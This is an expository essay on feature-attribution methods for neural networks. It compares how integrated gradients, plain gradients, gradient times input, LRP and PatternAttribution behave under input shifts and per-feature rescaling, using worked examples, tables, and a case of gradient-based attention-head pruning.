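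Tan also reports that no baseline can keep the explanation unchanged under a patterned shift. The explanation changed when Tan added a cross to every digit and to the zero baseline. This conflicts with the proof above, which allows a different shift for each pixel. Tan trained both fully connected and convolutional networks, and one possible cause is a convolutional layer, whose biases can't cancel out a cross.

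Tan's explanation relies on a curve that shows how undecided the network is about each uniform grey image. A uniform shift slides this curve sideways, while a cross distorts it. But once the baseline includes the cross, none of the images IG uses needs to be uniform grey, so the distorted curve does little to explain the attributions.

Tan's proposed baseline is the image for which the network's class probabilities are as even as possible. For f2, that image is the original network's baseline plus m. A search over all images can therefore find the shifted baseline for any constant shift, but a search over uniform greys can do so only if the shift is also uniform.

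### When the method itself is at fault

Affine scale invariance excuses IG's failure on the shift test only if someone converts the baseline along with the inputs. In Sun and Sundararajan's business examples, the baseline is a set of measurements. For an image classifier, it is usually an invented picture, and the easiest one to enter is all zeros. If an engineer later changes the preprocessing but leaves the zeros unchanged, the code still runs without an error and produces a plausible map. The shift test with a fixed baseline reproduces this mistake, so it is a fair test of IG used with its usual default baseline.

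Gradient times input and the basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) are harder to defend, because their zero reference is built in and users can't convert it to match the shifted input. Fixing this requires changing the method, for instance by multiplying the gradient by x − x′ instead of x, where x′ is the reference.

A method can accept a baseline and still use zero as a fixed reference internally. Sun and Sundararajan warn against explaining the change between two points by attributing each point relative to zero and subtracting the results. They point out that this describes a change from the first point to zero and then to the second, and that it violates affine scale invariance.

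The function f(x) = x₁x₂ shows how badly this can fail. Moving from (1, 1) to (2, 1) changes only the first feature and raises the output from 1 to 2. IG between the two points gives (1, 0). IG from zero gives (0.5, 0.5) for the first point and (1, 1) for the second. Subtracting gives (0.5, 0.5), which assigns half the change to the second feature even though it stayed the same. If we add 1 to both features at both points and correct the function, the same procedure gives (0, 1), so the method fails even when the experimenter has converted everything.

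The axiom also doesn't help in choosing a baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi use it to shift the encoding so that any baseline x′ becomes zero, which leaves the attributions unchanged. Every baseline is therefore zero in some encoding, so a baseline can't be appropriate just because its value is zero.

They use this step to carry results over from cost sharing and conclude that IG is the only method that satisfies affine scale invariance together with four other axioms and some technical conditions. Lundstrom and colleagues reject this uniqueness claim because cost-sharing theory assumes that higher demand never lowers the cost, while a larger pixel value can lower a network's output. Their objection doesn't affect the proof that IG satisfies affine scale invariance, but it weakens the argument for uniqueness.

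Sundararajan and Najmi suggest choosing the baseline to suit whoever will read the explanation. For a rejected loan applicant, they would use a baseline with the applicant's own age. Age then gets no credit, and the explanation covers only things the applicant can change, such as finishing high school. They admit that choosing and interpreting a baseline takes extra effort. When no single baseline is compelling, they suggest averaging over many.

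### Rescaling reverses the verdicts

Affine scale invariance also covers changes of unit, which the shift test leaves out. To build a matching test, multiply each pixel by a positive scale factor cᵢ and divide its first-layer weights by the same number. The neuron's sum doesn't change:

Σ (wᵢ/cᵢ)(cᵢxᵢ) + b = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b

The biases don't change. If every pixel has the same scale factor, the correction is also exact for a convolutional network with zero padding, because scaling zero still gives zero.

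Multiplying a pixel by cᵢ divides the derivative with respect to that pixel by cᵢ, as in the third step of the proof. Plain gradients therefore change and gradient times input doesn't, the opposite of what happens under a shift. The table shows the two-pixel network with pixels stored from 0 to 1, with pixels stored from 0 to 255, and with only the first pixel multiplied by 10.

| | 0 to 1 | 0 to 255 | First pixel × 10 |
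|---|---|---|---|
| Image | (1, 0.5) | (255, 127.5) | (10, 0.5) |
| Bias | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Output | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient | (2, −1) | (0.0078, −0.0039) | (0.2, −1) |
| Gradient times input | (2, −0.5) | (2, −0.5) | (2, −0.5) |

Switching pixel values from 0–1 to 0–255 divides every gradient by 255. The ranking of the pixels stays the same, and software that stretches each map to fill its colour range would draw the same picture. Scaling features by different factors can change the ranking. In the last column, the second pixel now ranks above the first, although the network behaves as before.

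This is a realistic problem for tables, where each column has its own unit. Suppose a credit model's score rises by 0.02 for every thousand dollars of income and by 0.01 for every year of age, so the gradient ranks income above age. If the lender records income in single dollars instead, the income gradient drops to 0.00002 and age ranks above income.

The other methods can be sorted in the same way:

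| Method | Constant shift | Separate scale factor for each feature |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | Passes | Fails |
| Gradient times input | Fails | Passes |
| LRP, basic rule | Fails | Passes |
| LRP, squared-weight rule | Passes | Fails |
| LRP, bounded-pixel rule, bounds converted | Passes | Passes |
| IG, baseline fixed at zero | Fails | Passes |
| IG, baseline converted | Passes | Passes |
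| PatternAttribution, old patterns reused | Passes | Fails |
| PatternAttribution, ReLU patterns estimated again | Fails in general | Passes |

IG with a zero baseline passes the rescaling test because rescaling leaves zero unchanged. PatternAttribution unexpectedly fails if it keeps its old patterns, because they no longer match the new weights. Estimating the patterns again fixes this, since they grow by the same factors by which the weights shrink.

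The remark by Kindermans and colleagues about networks with different weights is wrong about gradients in general but right in this case. But they didn't run a rescaling test, so gradients failed none of their tests.

Even the cat from the earlier experiment can appear in a gradient map. Let g be the gradient at one digit and s the picture that a manipulator wants, with a positive score for every pixel. Choosing

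cᵢ = |gᵢ| / sᵢ

gives a new gradient whose absolute value is exactly s, as long as no gradient is zero. In the two-pixel network, a target of (3, 3) needs scale factors of 2/3 and 1/3. The weights become (3, −3), the image becomes (0.67, 0.17), and the output is still 2. Gradient times input, which the designed shift turned into a cat, still gives (2, −0.5).

Similar rescalings can occur inside a network. In a transformer, components called attention heads determine which words influence one another. Multiplying one set of a head's weights by c and a matching set by 1/c changes the gradients of those weights but not the network's output. *Same Function, Different Gradients* proves that such rescalings can put the heads in any order of gradient size, provided that none of the gradients involved is zero.

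This matters to engineers who shrink a model by removing the heads with the smallest gradients. One test used two versions of a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The versions made identical predictions, but this method removed 22 heads from each, and four of the 22 differed. Afterward, one version was 94.84% accurate and the other 50.92%, about as good as guessing.

A defender of plain gradients can reply that a derivative is a rate per unit, so it has to change when the unit does, just as a speed changes between miles and kilometres per hour. That is a good defence, but the same kind of defence applies to IG with a baseline left at zero. In both cases the numbers differ because they measure different things, and the user has to know the unit or the baseline to read them correctly. Anyone who rejects this defence for IG and insists on identical scores should also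 fail plain gradients on the rescaling test.

How much each weakness matters depends on the data. Pixels in a greyscale image share one unit, and standard preprocessing for ImageNet photographs divides the three colour channels by nearly equal numbers, so rescaling hardly affects the order of the gradients. A shift can still change a zero-baseline map beyond recognition. Both problems arise in a table of incomes, ages and distances, where a ranking by plain gradients depends on the units of each column.
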